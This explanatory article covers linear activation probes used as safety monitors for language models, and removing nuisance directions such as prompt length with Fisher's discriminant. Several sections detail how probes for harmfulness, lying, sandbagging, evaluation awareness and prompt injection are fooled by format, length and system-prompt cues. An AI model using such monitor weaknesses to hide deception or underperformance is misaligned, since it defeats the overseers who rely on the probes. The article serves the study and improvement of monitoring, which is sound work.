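# Removing nuisance directions with Fisher's linear discriminant before training safety probes

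## Linear probes, nuisances and Fisher's discriminant

A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input and scores the text for some property, such as whether a user's request is harmful. AI developers and safety researchers use probes as monitors because they take little compute to run. If the harmful examples in a probe's labelled training set are longer than the harmless ones, the probe may learn to score length instead of harmfulness. One proposed remedy uses Fisher's linear discriminant, which the statistician Ronald Fisher devised in the 1930s to tell species of iris apart, to find the direction in activation space that best separates long prompts from short ones. Researchers then remove that direction from every activation before training the probe.

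### Activations and probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector for each token, often several thousand numbers long, called an activation. A prompt of 500 tokens therefore yields 500 activations at each layer, and most probes reduce these to a single vector or score. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) tested four ways of pooling them: averaging over the tokens, taking the largest value in each coordinate, keeping only the last token's vector, and taking a weighted average. An averaged vector is also called an activation.

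A linear probe computes a score s(x) = wᵀx + b, which is a weighted sum of the coordinates of the activation x plus a constant. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes how researchers at Google DeepMind trained such probes. They ran prompts with known labels through the model and saved the activations at one layer near the middle. They then adjusted w and b by gradient descent to minimize cross-entropy, a loss that grows when the probe assigns high probability to the wrong label. They did not change the language model. The trained probe scores each new prompt, and if the score exceeds a threshold, the developer can step in before the model answers.

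Probes are attractive because they add almost nothing to the cost of running the model, which computes its activations anyway. Having a second language model read every conversation can double that cost. Kramár and colleagues' best probes, which are more elaborate than linear ones, roughly matched a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. Google DeepMind has since deployed probes in Gemini to detect cyberattack requests.

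A safety probe is a probe for any safety-relevant property, not only misuse. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for reward hacking, where an agent earns its reward by cheating at the task. *SynthDeception* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, describes training probes to detect deception and sabotage by agents. Results on lying are more mixed. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving tested two activation probes and other detectors on 31 models. The probes did better on more capable models when a prompt had told the model to lie, but their performance dropped sharply on models that the researchers had trained to hold hidden beliefs.

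Positive examples of the behaviours that matter most may also be very scarce. Tyagi and Heimersheim trained probes on as few as one to ten positives. With so few, a probe can learn almost any feature the positives share instead of the target behaviour.

### AUROC, targets and nuisances

The usual measure of a probe is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives 0.5, and ranking every positive above every negative gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it needs no threshold and does not change with the proportion of positives in the test set.

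It also has a limitation that motivates the whole subject. The target, T, is the property that the probe should detect. A nuisance, N, is another property that may be correlated with the target in the training data. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) gives a simple illustration. It compares two scores, T and T + αN, where T and N are each 0 or 1 and α lies between 0 and 1. For example, T = 1 could mark a harmful prompt and N = 1 a long one, with α = 0.8.

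| Prompt | T | N | Score T | Score T + 0.8N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, long | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.8 |
| Harmful, short | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Harmless, long | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Harmless, short | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both scores are higher for every harmful prompt than for any harmless one, so both have an AUROC of 1. But padding a harmless prompt until it counts as long leaves the first score at 0 and raises the second to 0.8. Nuisance sensitivity is how far a score moves when only the nuisance changes, as a fraction of how far it moves when the target changes. It is 0 for the first score and 0.8 for the second.

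The score's dependence on length is harder to detect when length and harm are correlated. Suppose α is 1.5, so that a long harmless prompt outranks a short harmful one. If length and harm are independent and each splits the prompts in half, one in four pairs of harmful and harmless prompts is ranked in the wrong order, and AUROC falls to 0.75, which is easy to notice. But suppose 90 percent of harmful prompts are long and 90 percent of harmless ones are short. A pair is still ranked wrongly only when the harmful prompt is short and the harmless one is long, but this now has probability 0.1 × 0.1, so AUROC is 0.99. A score based only on length would get 0.90. Test data from the same source as the training data will not expose the problem, because they share the correlation.

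Real probes behave like this. Klein trained probes to score the sentiment about service in restaurant reviews, with sentiment about the food as the nuisance. The two sentiments matched in 90 percent of the training reviews. For the Qwen2.5-7B probes whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best, rewriting only the remarks about food moved the service score by 54 to 83 percent of the gap between the two service classes.

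Length is the most obvious nuisance. In *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026), a classifier using only prompt length distinguished mathematics problems from factual questions with about 96.5 percent accuracy until the researchers matched the lengths.

### Fisher's problem of 1936

In *The use of multiple measurements in taxonomic problems*, Fisher (1936) worked with the sepal length, sepal width, petal length and petal width of 150 iris flowers, fifty from each of three species. He wanted to combine these four measurements into one number that would distinguish two species. He looked for the weighted sum that makes the difference between the species' means as large as possible relative to the standard deviation within a species, as Mardia (2023) recounts in *Fisher's Pioneering work on Discriminant Analysis and its Impact on AI*.

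The same problem arises with activations in place of flowers. Write m for the mean difference, the vector from the average activation of one class to that of the other. Write Σ for the within-class covariance, the matrix that describes how activations vary among examples with the same label: its diagonal holds the variance of each coordinate, and the other entries record how pairs of coordinates vary together. A probe with weights w puts the two class averages wᵀm apart, and its scores have variance wᵀΣw within a class. Fisher's criterion is the squared gap over that variance:

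J(w) = (wᵀm)² / (wᵀΣw)

Doubling w changes nothing, since the factor cancels, so only the direction of w matters.

To find the best direction, change coordinates so that the denominator becomes trivial. Let u = Σ^(1/2) w. Then wᵀΣw is just uᵀu, the squared length of u, and wᵀm becomes uᵀq, where q = Σ^(−1/2) m. The criterion is now (uᵀq)² / (uᵀu). For a u of given length this is largest when u points along q. Changing back, w is proportional to Σ^(−1/2) q, which is

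w ∝ Σ⁻¹m

This is the Fisher direction. Weisstein's *Fisher's Criterion* states the same result, provided the within-class matrix is invertible. The change of coordinates is called whitening. It rescales and rotates the activations so that their within-class covariance is the identity matrix. A linear probe along the mean difference in whitened coordinates is equivalent to a probe along the Fisher direction in the original coordinates.

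A two-coordinate example shows what Σ⁻¹ does. Within each class, both coordinates have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8. The class means differ by 1 in the first coordinate and not at all in the second, so m = (1, 0). A probe along m ignores the second coordinate and achieves J = 1. The Fisher direction is proportional to (1, −0.8), which is 39 degrees from m, and it raises J to about 2.8. The second coordinate has the same mean in both classes but shares most of its noise with the first, so subtracting a multiple of it removes much of that noise from the score. If the classes are Gaussian, AUROC rises from 0.76 to 0.88.

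### The mean difference and logistic regression

Many probes, called difference-of-means or mass-mean probes, ignore Σ and use m as the weight vector. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) does this for a probe of whether a model is in a test or in deployment. Tyagi and Heimersheim note that the covariance-corrected version is equivalent to linear discriminant analysis (LDA), the modern name for classification along Fisher's direction. m and Fisher's direction coincide only if m is an eigenvector of Σ, for instance when the within-class noise is the same in every direction.

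Logistic regression searches directly for the weights that minimize cross-entropy on the labels, without estimating means or covariances as LDA does. Shen and Dong (2025) write in *Linear Discriminant Analysis with Gradient Optimization* that LDA can exploit the structure of its Gaussian model when that model is right, while logistic regression is more flexible when that model is wrong.

*How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) compared all three methods on activations of Llama-3.1-8B, using them to predict whether the model would obey the developer or the user when their instructions conflict. At each method's best layer, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) was 0.81 for the mean difference, 0.92 for logistic regression and 0.97 for the Fisher direction. A classifier given only metadata, such as the kind of instruction involved,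 reached 0.80, so the mean difference was only 0.01 more accurate than metadata alone.

The directions barely resembled one another. The absolute cosine between two directions is 1 if they lie along the same line and 0 if they are perpendicular. Averaged over layers, it was 0.022 between the mean difference and the Fisher direction, not much more than for two random vectors with as many coordinates. Between the Fisher direction and logistic regression it was 0.296. This second value would be 1 with Gaussian classes, a shared covariance and unlimited data. It could be lower because the assumptions about the classes fail or because the estimates are noisy, since the logistic regression was fitted to 5,000 examples with about 4,000 coordinates each.

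Elsewhere the gain from Σ⁻¹ is small. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026) fitted Fisher directions for harmful prompts because prompts with the same label still differ in length, wording and style, and the mean difference doesn't correct for that variation. Its detector's F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms on a scale to 100, was 0.5 to 0.8 points higher than with plain mean differences. The improvement was statistically significant, but it is hardly enough on its own to justify switching to Fisher directions.

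### Two claims that often get merged

People often call Fisher's direction "optimal", and the word covers two different claims.

One is the result derived above, that Σ⁻¹m has the largest ratio of between-class to within-class variance of any direction. The derivation used only means and a covariance matrix, so the activations can be skewed, multimodal or heavy-tailed, and the two classes can have different covariances as long as Σ is their average. Mardia points out that Fisher set up the problem without assuming any distribution, and assumed normality only to calculate the misclassification rate. In *The Statistical Utilization of Multiple Measurements*, Fisher (1938) wrote that his function discriminates better than any other linear function. This claim holds without further assumptions if "better" means a larger ratio of between-class to within-class variance.

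Bayes optimality is a much stronger property. A Bayes-optimal classifier has the lowest error rate of any classifier, linear or not. Fisher's direction yields one, given the right threshold, if both classes are Gaussian and have the same covariance. The best possible rule compares the probability of x under each class, weighted by how common the classes are. For a Gaussian class with mean μ, the logarithm of that probability is −½(x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) plus a constant. When one class's expression is subtracted from the other's, the quadratic term xᵀΣ⁻¹x cancels because both classes have the same Σ. This leaves xᵀΣ⁻¹m plus a constant, which is a linear probe along Fisher's direction. If the covariances differ, the quadratic term remains and the best boundary is curved.

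Equal covariance alone does not make a linear rule optimal. Suppose one class takes the values 0 and 2 with equal probability, and the other takes 1 and 3 with equal probability. Both have variance 1. A rule that uses all four values makes no errors, but the best single cut-off misclassifies a quarter of the examples when the classes are equally common. The LessWrong post *a necessity check for linear safety probes* says that the class mean is Bayes-optimal only when the classes have identical covariance, and mentions no other condition. But even for Gaussian classes with identical covariance, the optimal direction is Σ⁻¹m, which matches the mean difference m only when m is an eigenvector of Σ.

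Bayes optimality also holds only for a particular distribution, which is a problem for safety probes. If long prompts are usually harmful in the training data, then length is evidence of harm there, and the rule with the lowest error on that data will generally use it. A probe can therefore be optimal for its training distribution and still be unfit to deploy.

### The practice and its two rivals

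Fisher's formula works for any two classes, so it can locate a nuisance as easily as a target. Write δ for the mean difference between the two values of the nuisance (long minus short, say) and τ for the mean difference between the two values of the target. The practice under examination has three steps:

1. Label every training example with its value of the nuisance.
2. Compute the nuisance's Fisher direction Σ⁻¹δ, with Σ measured among examples that share a nuisance label, scale it to a unit vector v, and replace each activation x by x − (vᵀx)v, which has no component along v.
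3. Train the probe for the target on the activations that remain.

The result is still a linear probe on the original activations, but its weights are perpendicular to v. Klein tested a similar method that removes the nuisance's mean-difference directions, measured within each target class, instead of a Fisher direction.

Supporters of deletion argue that a developer who can name a nuisance should remove it before training, so the probe can't learn to rely on it. Supporters of reweighting would keep every direction and build the probe as Σ⁻¹τ, Fisher's direction for the target. A nuisance such as length varies a good deal among prompts with the same target label, so Σ is large along it and Σ⁻¹ shrinks its weight, with no need for nuisance labels. Others think the problem is the training set. They would leave the activations alone and match the lengths, rebalance the examples or write new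 ones until the nuisance no longer predicts the target.

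## How prompt length and format get into probe scores

Prompt length and format can affect a probe's score through the training data, the model's activations, and the rule that combines token scores into a single score. Deleting a direction can stop a probe from relying on a correlation in its training data, but it does not change how the probe combines token scores.

### Training prompts from different sources

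Training sets often take their positive and negative examples from different sources, which differ in more than the property the probe is meant to detect. Some datasets reduce this difference by matching topics. JailbreakBench, which Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) used in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, pairs harmful requests with benign ones on the same themes, so that topic alone doesn't distinguish them. But the paired prompts may still differ in length or phrasing.

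A probe will pick up such a difference even if the nuisance has no natural connection to the target. In ordinary reviews, first-person writing has nothing to do with sentiment. Klein correlated the two in the training data, then edited test reviews to change the grammatical person. The edits moved the scores of the competitive probes by a median of 12 to 17 percent of the gap between the classes. Almost all of this shift disappeared when Klein trained on data without the correlation.

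The clearest experiment on format concerns evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. Researchers usually train probes for it on benchmark questions and real users' chats, which differ greatly in format. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) varied origin and format separately to get four sets of prompts. Devbunova trained a standard probe on Llama-3.1-8B with only the usual contrast, the first and third rows below, and a second probe with all four sets. In the second probe's training data, format no longer predicted the label.

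| Prompts | Origin | Format | Standard probe: called evaluation | Four-set probe: called evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Evaluation | Benchmark | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening lines from a dialogue benchmark | Evaluation | Free-form | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User requests | Deployment | Free-form | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests rewritten as benchmark questions | Deployment | Benchmark | 94.5% | 7.2% |

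The standard probe's predictions matched format almost perfectly and didn't depend on origin. The probe can't have learned to use length, because Devbunova matched the length distributions of its two training sets (before matching, the median was 248 characters for benchmark questions and 113 for user requests). Tone doesn't explain the result either. When Devbunova rewrote user requests in a formal academic style without the benchmark template, the probe classified almost none of them as evaluation.

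The labels are open to dispute, though. A user's request rewritten as a four-option question arguably is a test question, so flagging it isn't clearly a mistake. The opening line of a dialogue, meanwhile, doesn't obviously belong to a test. The second probe scored 100 percent on those lines, but it may have learned to recognise the dataset they came from, since Devbunova tested it on held-out prompts from the same four sets. The experiment shows that the standard probe responds to format, but it is much weaker evidence that the second probe detects whether a prompt is an evaluation.

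*Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, June 2026) reaches a similar conclusion on worse evidence. They trained probes on Qwen3-14B to distinguish deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning, with 250 problems of each type, and accuracy reached 100 percent. They then residualized the activations by subtracting whatever a linear regression could predict from known nuisances, in this case the source benchmark, the number of answer options and the length of the response. Accuracy fell to about 33.5 percent, compared with 33.3 percent for guessing.

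But each type of reasoning came from its own benchmark, so the source determines the label. Subtracting what the source predicts gives all three classes practically the same average activation, so a linear probe would fail however clearly the model represented types of reasoning. The drop in accuracy therefore follows from the design. It shows that these data can't separate reasoning from format, which is a good reason to distrust the original 100 percent, but it doesn't show which of the two the probe used. It also doesn't show the effect of length, which the regression removed along with everything else.

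### Probes for harmful requests and lies

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained classifiers on the last token's activation to recognise malicious prompts. On seven models, accuracy exceeded 98 percent on held-out prompts from the training sources, but the classifiers detected only between 0 and 43.4 percent of prompts in two unfamiliar malicious collections. These are detection rates at a fixed threshold. If the new prompts shifted every score downwards, the classifiers could still have ranked malicious prompts above benign ones, which AUROC would have shown.

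In a follow-up experiment, GPT-4o replaced the harmful content of malicious prompts with something harmless while keeping the grammar and length, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. Classifiers on three models recognised only 8 to 37 percent of these cleaned prompts as benign. When GPT-4o paraphrased the cleaned prompts to remove their typical phrasing, the figure rose to between 83 and 100 percent. The classifiers were evidently responding to phrasing. They may also have been responding to length, because the cleaned prompts were as long as the malicious originals and the paraphrases may not have been.

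Role-play exposes other cues that affect lie detectors. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 responses from three models. Each model answered every question once as a helpful assistant and once as a character with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Most of the eight earlier probes they tested on Llama 3.3 70B separated true answers from false ones with an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.94.

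The system prompt revealed which responses were false, since every false response followed an instruction to play a character. The researchers therefore placed both the true and false responses after the character's system prompt. The score of Cooney, Africa and Irving's probe, which asks the model whether it just lied, fell from 0.901 to 0.328. The score of a probe trained on instructions to be honest or dishonest fell from 0.862 to 0.438, but two other probes' scores hardly changed.

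To find out what the failing probes were detecting, von Klinski and colleagues built tests in which truth and a suspected cue point in opposite directions. One test asks the model to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets, then pairs the correct answer in round brackets with a wrong answer in square brackets. All but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.4, which means they tended to rank the wrong answer in the requested format above the correct answer in the other format. The exception scored 0.956, but it had ranked the role-play answers backwards. Two more tests covered how likely the model was to give an answer and whether the character believed it.

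A new probe, whose training data included examples where the system prompt required false answers, scored 0.976 on the role-play data with the shared system prompt. This is strong evidence that compliance and likelihood were part of the problem. But on Gemma 4 31B, the probe that uses a question about lying passed all three tests almost perfectly and still scored 0.171 on the role-play data, so some other cue must also be involved. Length could be one, since none of the tests varied it separately.

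Sometimes the text reveals the behaviour, for example when a system prompt tells the model to underperform. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* examines probes for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), sycophancy and bias. Filtering out the tokens that revealed the behaviour lowered AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting. On models trained to behave this way without ever putting it into words, AUROC was 0.51 for sandbagging and 0.58 for bias, compared with 0.89 and 0.74 in unfiltered evaluations.

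Relying on an instruction to underperform is somewhat different from relying on format, because the instruction is real evidence of underperformance and a monitor should use it when it is present. But a probe that depends on the instruction could miss a model that underperforms without being told to. Filtering also leaves the probe fewer tokens, so the shorter text could explain part of the 8 to 38 point difference, but it can't explain the results on the specially trained models.

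### Experiments that isolate length

Isolating the effect of length requires an experiment that changes or removes only length. *Rift* (2026) comes close. It proposes a deception signal based on the rank of a prompt's activation matrix, and that rank depends on the number of tokens. The prompts that told the model to lie were longer than the honest ones, so the researchers padded the honest ones with repeated "Note:" tokens until the lengths matched. AUROC on 20 geographical facts stayed at 1.000, and *Rift* concludes that the gap in the signal reflects deception rather than length.

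In the paper's own results, however, padding raised the average signal for honest prompts from 0.160 to 0.179, compared with 0.238 for lies, so length accounted for about a quarter of the original gap. The signal isn't a linear probe, but as in the earlier example of long and short prompts, AUROC didn't reflect the shift because every lie still ranked above its honest counterpart.

In other cases length explains the whole score. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) tested whether hedging words such as "maybe" and "wait" predict if Qwen3-8B has solved a mathematics problem correctly. The count of these words had an AUROC of 0.807, which fell to 0.474 after the researchers residualized the count on output length. The predictor here is a word count, but an activation probe trained on the same responses could easily learn the same shortcut. By contrast, the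 activation probe in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) fell only from 0.881 to 0.842 with the effect of prompt length removed.

Matching length can also reveal that something other than length is responsible for a probe's score. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026) examined a probe for prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads, here a banner on a screenshot. The probe mostly detected whether a banner was present. When the researchers replaced the malicious banner with a benign one of the same layout, colour, font and position and roughly the same length, the probe still separated these screens from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.993. Its AUROC for distinguishing malicious from benign banners was only 0.718, on 20 examples of each.

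There is good evidence that format and phrasing contaminate probes, sometimes almost completely. The evidence on length is thinner, and the effect of length varies enormously with the data. A developer who finds that positive examples are longer than negative ones should measure how much the probe depends on length before assuming that length is the main problem.

### Length in the activations

A correlation in the training data can mislead a probe only if the activations contain the nuisance in a form the probe can use. Length meets this condition. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict how many tokens a model would write, using only the activations at the last token of the prompt. On natural-language datasets, the probes' error was 57 to 88 percent of the error from the best constant guess. For Llama-3.1-8B on school mathematics problems,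 the probe was off by 42 tokens on average, compared with 59 for the constant guess.

Using only the prompt's length and vocabulary gave about half of that improvement. The rest suggests that the model's activations contain more information about its coming answer than these simple features do. Further experiments support this. Probes trained on one natural-language dataset beat the constant guess on 29 of 44 combinations of model and unfamiliar dataset, and adding the probe's direction to Llama's activations at one layer made its answers longer. But the prediction probes read all layers at once, so their accuracy overstates what a safety probe could find at a single layer.

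Matching prompt lengths may not be enough for a harmfulness probe. Models often refuse harmful requests in a sentence or two and answer harmless ones at length. If the activations at the end of the prompt encode the expected length of the answer, a probe can use that to tell harmful from harmless requests even when the prompts are equally long. It would then fail on the harmful prompts that matter most, the ones the model is about to answer in full.

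The length of a response so far is readable at earlier layers than its eventual length. In *LARFT*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) regressed response length on the activations of Qwen2.5-7B at each layer. They could read the length from the last token of a response from about layer 2 onwards, but from the first token only from around layer 10. A probe near the middle of the network would have access to both.

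In *Length Representations in Large Language Models*, Moon, Choi and colleagues (2025) predicted a token's position in the output with an R² of up to 0.99, where 1 is perfect prediction. They used a small neural network with a hidden layer, so their result shows that the information is present but not that it lies along one direction. A model can encode length along a curve, and then no single direction contains all of it.

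These experiments decode the length of the model's output, and similar experiments on long prompts would be useful. Asking the model how long its prompt is can't replace them. *Context Language Models* (2026) asked three models to estimate the length of their context, and on long inputs the answers clustered at a few recurring values, such as 6,200 or 9,800 tokens. A probe might still find the length in the activations even when the model can't report it.

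### Pooling over tokens

A developer can score every token with a linear probe and then pool the scores, instead of pooling the activations first. The pooling methods in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) include taking the maximum score or the highest average over any window of fixed length. Averaging a linear probe's scores gives the same result as scoring the average activation, but taking the maximum tends to give longer prompts higher scores, even if the scores of individual tokens don't depend on length.

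Suppose each token's score is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution, whatever the prompt. The chance that all n scores fall below t is Φ(t)ⁿ, where Φ(t) is the chance that one does. Differentiating gives the distribution of the maximum, and its expected value is

E[max] = ∫ t · n φ(t) Φ(t)ⁿ⁻¹ dt

where φ is the normal density. This is about 1.87 for 20 tokens and 3.04 for 500. The highest of all 520 scores is equally likely to be any of them, so it belongs to the longer prompt with probability 500/520. A probe that outputs pure noise therefore separates long prompts from short ones with an AUROC of 0.96.

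The effect on false alarms is just as large. If 1 percent of harmless 20-token prompts exceed the threshold and token scores are independent, a harmless 500-token prompt has 25 times as many chances to exceed it, and does so with probability 1 − 0.99²⁵, or 22 percent. In practice, the scores of neighbouring tokens are correlated, which leaves fewer independent chances, so the false-alarm rate rises more slowly with length, but it still rises.

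Kramár and colleagues ran into this problem with probes for cyberattack requests. They trained most of their probes only on short prompts, chose thresholds on short prompts, and then tested on prompts that were mostly code and averaged over 900,000 tokens.

| Probe | False alarms, short | False alarms, long | Missed attacks, short | Missed attacks, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over tokens | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 99.13% |
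| Linear, maximum of a moving average | 1.01% | 13.55% | 11.37% | 1.73% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 1.12% | 82.14% | 9.51% | 0.0% |
| Attention with rolling windows | 0.7% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 3.03% |

The two linear probes are the most useful comparison because they are trained the same way and differ only in pooling at test time. Averaging dilutes an attack because a 200-token request in a 900,000-token prompt gets only 1/4,500 of the weight in the score. It also makes the scores of long harmless prompts vary less. Taking the maximum instead catches almost all the attacks that averaging misses, but it produces 27 times as many false alarms on long prompts.

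MultiMax adds up the maxima of several separately learned scores, called heads. With 20 heads, it flagged 82 percent of harmless long prompts, compared with 7.76 percent with the default number. This is roughly what the calculation would predict, since each extra head adds its own upward shift. The comparison doesn't prove that explanation, because the researchers report one selected training run for each design, and the long prompts differ from the short ones in content as well as length. The rolling-window probe also takes a maximum but largely avoided these false positives.

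Streaming detectors score a response while the model writes it. If they flag the response as soon as any token crosses the threshold, they are in effect taking a maximum over the token scores. Garg, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, built a streaming detector that assigns each token a risk q and computes the total as 1 − ∏(1 − q), which can never go down. If every token has a risk of 0.001, the total passes their threshold of 0.5 after 693 tokens, even if the text is harmless. Training can push q below 0.001, but on one of their two benchmarks, most of the false alarms from both their detector and the rival they tested still came from the longest fifth of safe responses.

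Developers have a reason to accept some of this, because max pooling detects a single incriminating sentence wherever it appears in a long text. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), a study of hallucination detection, max pooling had the highest average AUROC in all six tests on long answers. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), max pooling did worse than reading the last token in all six comparisons, by up to 0.10, but the researchers had fitted the direction to last tokens only.

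Deleting a length direction from the token activations does not remove the bias. In the calculation, token scores have the same distribution in short and long prompts, so there is no length direction to find. Where one does exist, deleting it leaves scores that still vary from token to token, and the largest of 500 scores will still tend to exceed the largest of 20. Deletion can help more if the developer first pools the activations by taking the largest value in each coordinate, because the pooled vectors themselves shift with length. If the developer takes the maximum over scores instead, they have to correct for length after the probe, for instance by using a threshold that rises with the number of tokens or a different pooling rule.

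## The case for deleting nuisance directions before training

The case for deletion is strongest when positive examples are scarce. Suppose a developer has 20 examples of an agent sabotaging its task, and nearly all of them are long. A classifier can't learn to separate sabotage from length from those examples alone. But the developer has millions of ordinary prompts, and a tokenizer can measure the exact length of each one without hand labeling. The developer can estimate the length direction from those prompts and delete it before training. The probe will then give that direction no weight, however closely length and sabotage coincide in the examples.

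Probably the best argument for deletion is that the developer can learn a nuisance direction, such as prompt length, from plentiful ordinary prompts and save the scarce positive examples for learning the target. If the ordinary prompts are all harmless, the length direction is also less likely to capture harmfulness than if the developer estimated it from a dataset where the harmful prompts were longer.

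Deletion also saves work and data. A developer who runs several probes at the same layer can compute one projection and use it for all of them. Deletion keeps every training example, whereas balancing the classes by prompt length can discard most of them. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 harmful prompts, 90 percent of them long, and 1,000 harmless prompts, 90 percent of them short. If the developer drops examples until both classes have the same number of long prompts and the same number of short ones, at most 400 of the 2,000 remain.

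The argument assumes that length is encoded along one or a few directions, and that a probe can still detect the target after those directions are deleted. Speaker recognition engineers relied on a similar assumption two decades ago.

### Telephone channels and speaker recognition

A speaker-verification system decides whether two recordings come from the same person. In the 2000s, many systems turned each recording into one long vector and classified the vectors with a support vector machine (SVM), usually linear. The vectors also reflected the handset and the telephone line, so one person on two phones could look like two people. *Channel compensation for SVM speaker recognition* (Solomonoff, Quillen and Campbell, 2004) was one of the papers that introduced nuisance attribute projection (NAP), which deletes a small set of directions from every vector before training.

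Vesnicer and Mihelič (2008), in *The Likelihood Ratio Decision Criterion for Nuisance Attribute Projection*, describe how to find those directions. The engineer computes a vector for each recording, averages each speaker's vectors, and subtracts that average from each of the speaker's vectors. What remains is variation between recordings of the same voice. Principal component analysis (PCA) then finds the directions in which this remainder varies most, and NAP projects them out. The method needs several recordings of each speaker, but no record of which phone the speaker used. Campbell, Karam and Sturim, in *Speaker Comparison with Inner Product Discriminant Functions*, justify the projection by assuming that nuisances occupy a small subspace. They argue that a classifier can recognise a channel from a vector's position along a single direction, so removing such directions removes what is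 specific to the channel.

These engineers also had very few positive examples. *Variability Compensated Support Vector Machines Applied to Speaker Verification* (Karam and Campbell, 2009) reports an SVM system with an equal error rate of 5.0 percent when it was trained on one conversation from a speaker, 2.9 percent with three and 2.6 percent with eight. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where false acceptances and false rejections are equally common. One conversation can't show how a person's voice varies from call to call, so NAP estimates that variation from many other speakers. A developer with 20 examples of sabotage would similarly estimate nuisance variation from ordinary prompts.

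In *Analysis of Subspace Within-Class Covariance Normalization for SVM-based Speaker Verification* (2008), Lu, Dong and colleagues tested nuisance attribute projection (NAP) on vectors with 26,112 coordinates. Deleting 60 directions lowered the equal error rate from 6.30 to 5.54 percent. In *Simple and Efficient Speaker Comparison using Approximate KL Divergence* (2010), Campbell and Karam credit this kind of channel compensation with most of the improvement in their earlier systems. The evidence is relevant to probes because the test used new conversations from real telephone calls, so the nuisance could change between training and use.

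But NAP doesn't use Fisher's discriminant. It deletes the directions of greatest variance within a speaker, whether or not they identify a handset, and it uses labels only for the target, which is the speaker. Lu and colleagues point out that these directions also contain a good deal of information about who is speaking. Their variant, discriminant NAP, looks for directions with high variance within speakers and low variance between them. This inverts Fisher's criterion but still uses the speaker as the label.

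Within-class covariance normalization (WCCN) multiplies by the inverse of the same covariance matrix, so that directions in which a speaker's recordings vary a lot count for less. This makes it a precursor of reweighting, the alternative to deletion. The inverse is hard to estimate in a very large space, so Hatch, Kajarekar and Stolcke (2006), in *Within-class covariance normalization for SVM-based speaker recognition*, applied it only within a smaller PCA subspace and then added back a weighted copy of the remaining coordinates. WCCN and NAP performed about equally well. Kajarekar and Stolcke (2007), in *NAP and WCCN*, found WCCN ahead on the 2005 benchmark of the US standards institute NIST and similar results for both on the 2006 one. In Lu and colleagues' test, ordinary WCCN reached 5.10 percent, somewhat better than NAP.

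Later systems used Fisher's discriminant, but to find directions that separate speakers. Kanagasundaram (2013) reports that Dehak and colleagues tried LDA, WCCN and NAP on i-vectors, a more compact representation of a recording. LDA keeps the directions best for the target and drops the rest, which is nearly the opposite of finding a nuisance and removing it.

### Brain scans, word vectors and images

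Researchers who train classifiers on brain scans often remove nuisances such as age or head movement by confound regression, also called residualization. This method uses nuisance labels but no discriminant, and it requires the nuisance value for every new scan. Prompt length would meet this requirement because it can be measured for any new prompt.

Projection became popular again with word vectors, which represent word meanings as lists of numbers and pick up social stereotypes from the text they are learned from. In 2016 Bolukbasi and colleagues estimated a gender direction by applying PCA to the differences between paired words, such as "she" and "he", and removed it from words that should be gender-neutral. *IsoAct* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists this work among the forerunners of iterative nullspace projection (INLP), published in 2020. INLP trains a linear classifier to predict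 the nuisance, projects out the classifier's weight vector, and repeats the process on what is left. LEACE, a later method, replaces the loop with a single formula.

INLP is the method closest to the practice examined here. It doesn't require LDA, but if its classifier is LDA, its first round deletes exactly Fisher's direction for the nuisance. In the INLP literature, however, Park and colleagues cite work showing that projection can erase valid associations between words, and other work showing that bias can survive outside the deleted direction.

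A developer who can change the nuisance directly may not need a discriminant. Kirti and Zylberberg (2026), in *Signal-Noise Factorization Isolates Nuisance Variation into Removable Subspaces*, distorted images of blood cells in 55 ways, subtracted each clean image's activation from its distorted counterpart's, and found the main directions of these differences. Projecting out directions estimated on separate images substantially improved accuracy on distorted ones. For prompt length, a developer could pad prompts and subtract the original prompts' activations from the padded prompts' activations. However, the networks that benefited had been specially trained to keep noise separate from each class's signal, and ordinary language models don't get this training.

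| Method | Labels used | Directions found | What the method does with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAP | Target (speaker) | Greatest variance within a speaker | Deletes them |
| Discriminant NAP | Target (speaker) | Fisher's criterion, inverted | Deletes them |
| WCCN | Target (speaker) | All directions | Reweights them |
| LDA on recordings | Target (speaker) | Fisher's directions for the target | Keeps them and drops the rest |
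| Confound regression | Nuisance value | Slope of a linear regression | Subtracts the predicted part |
| Word-vector debiasing | Paired words | Main differences within pairs | Deletes them |
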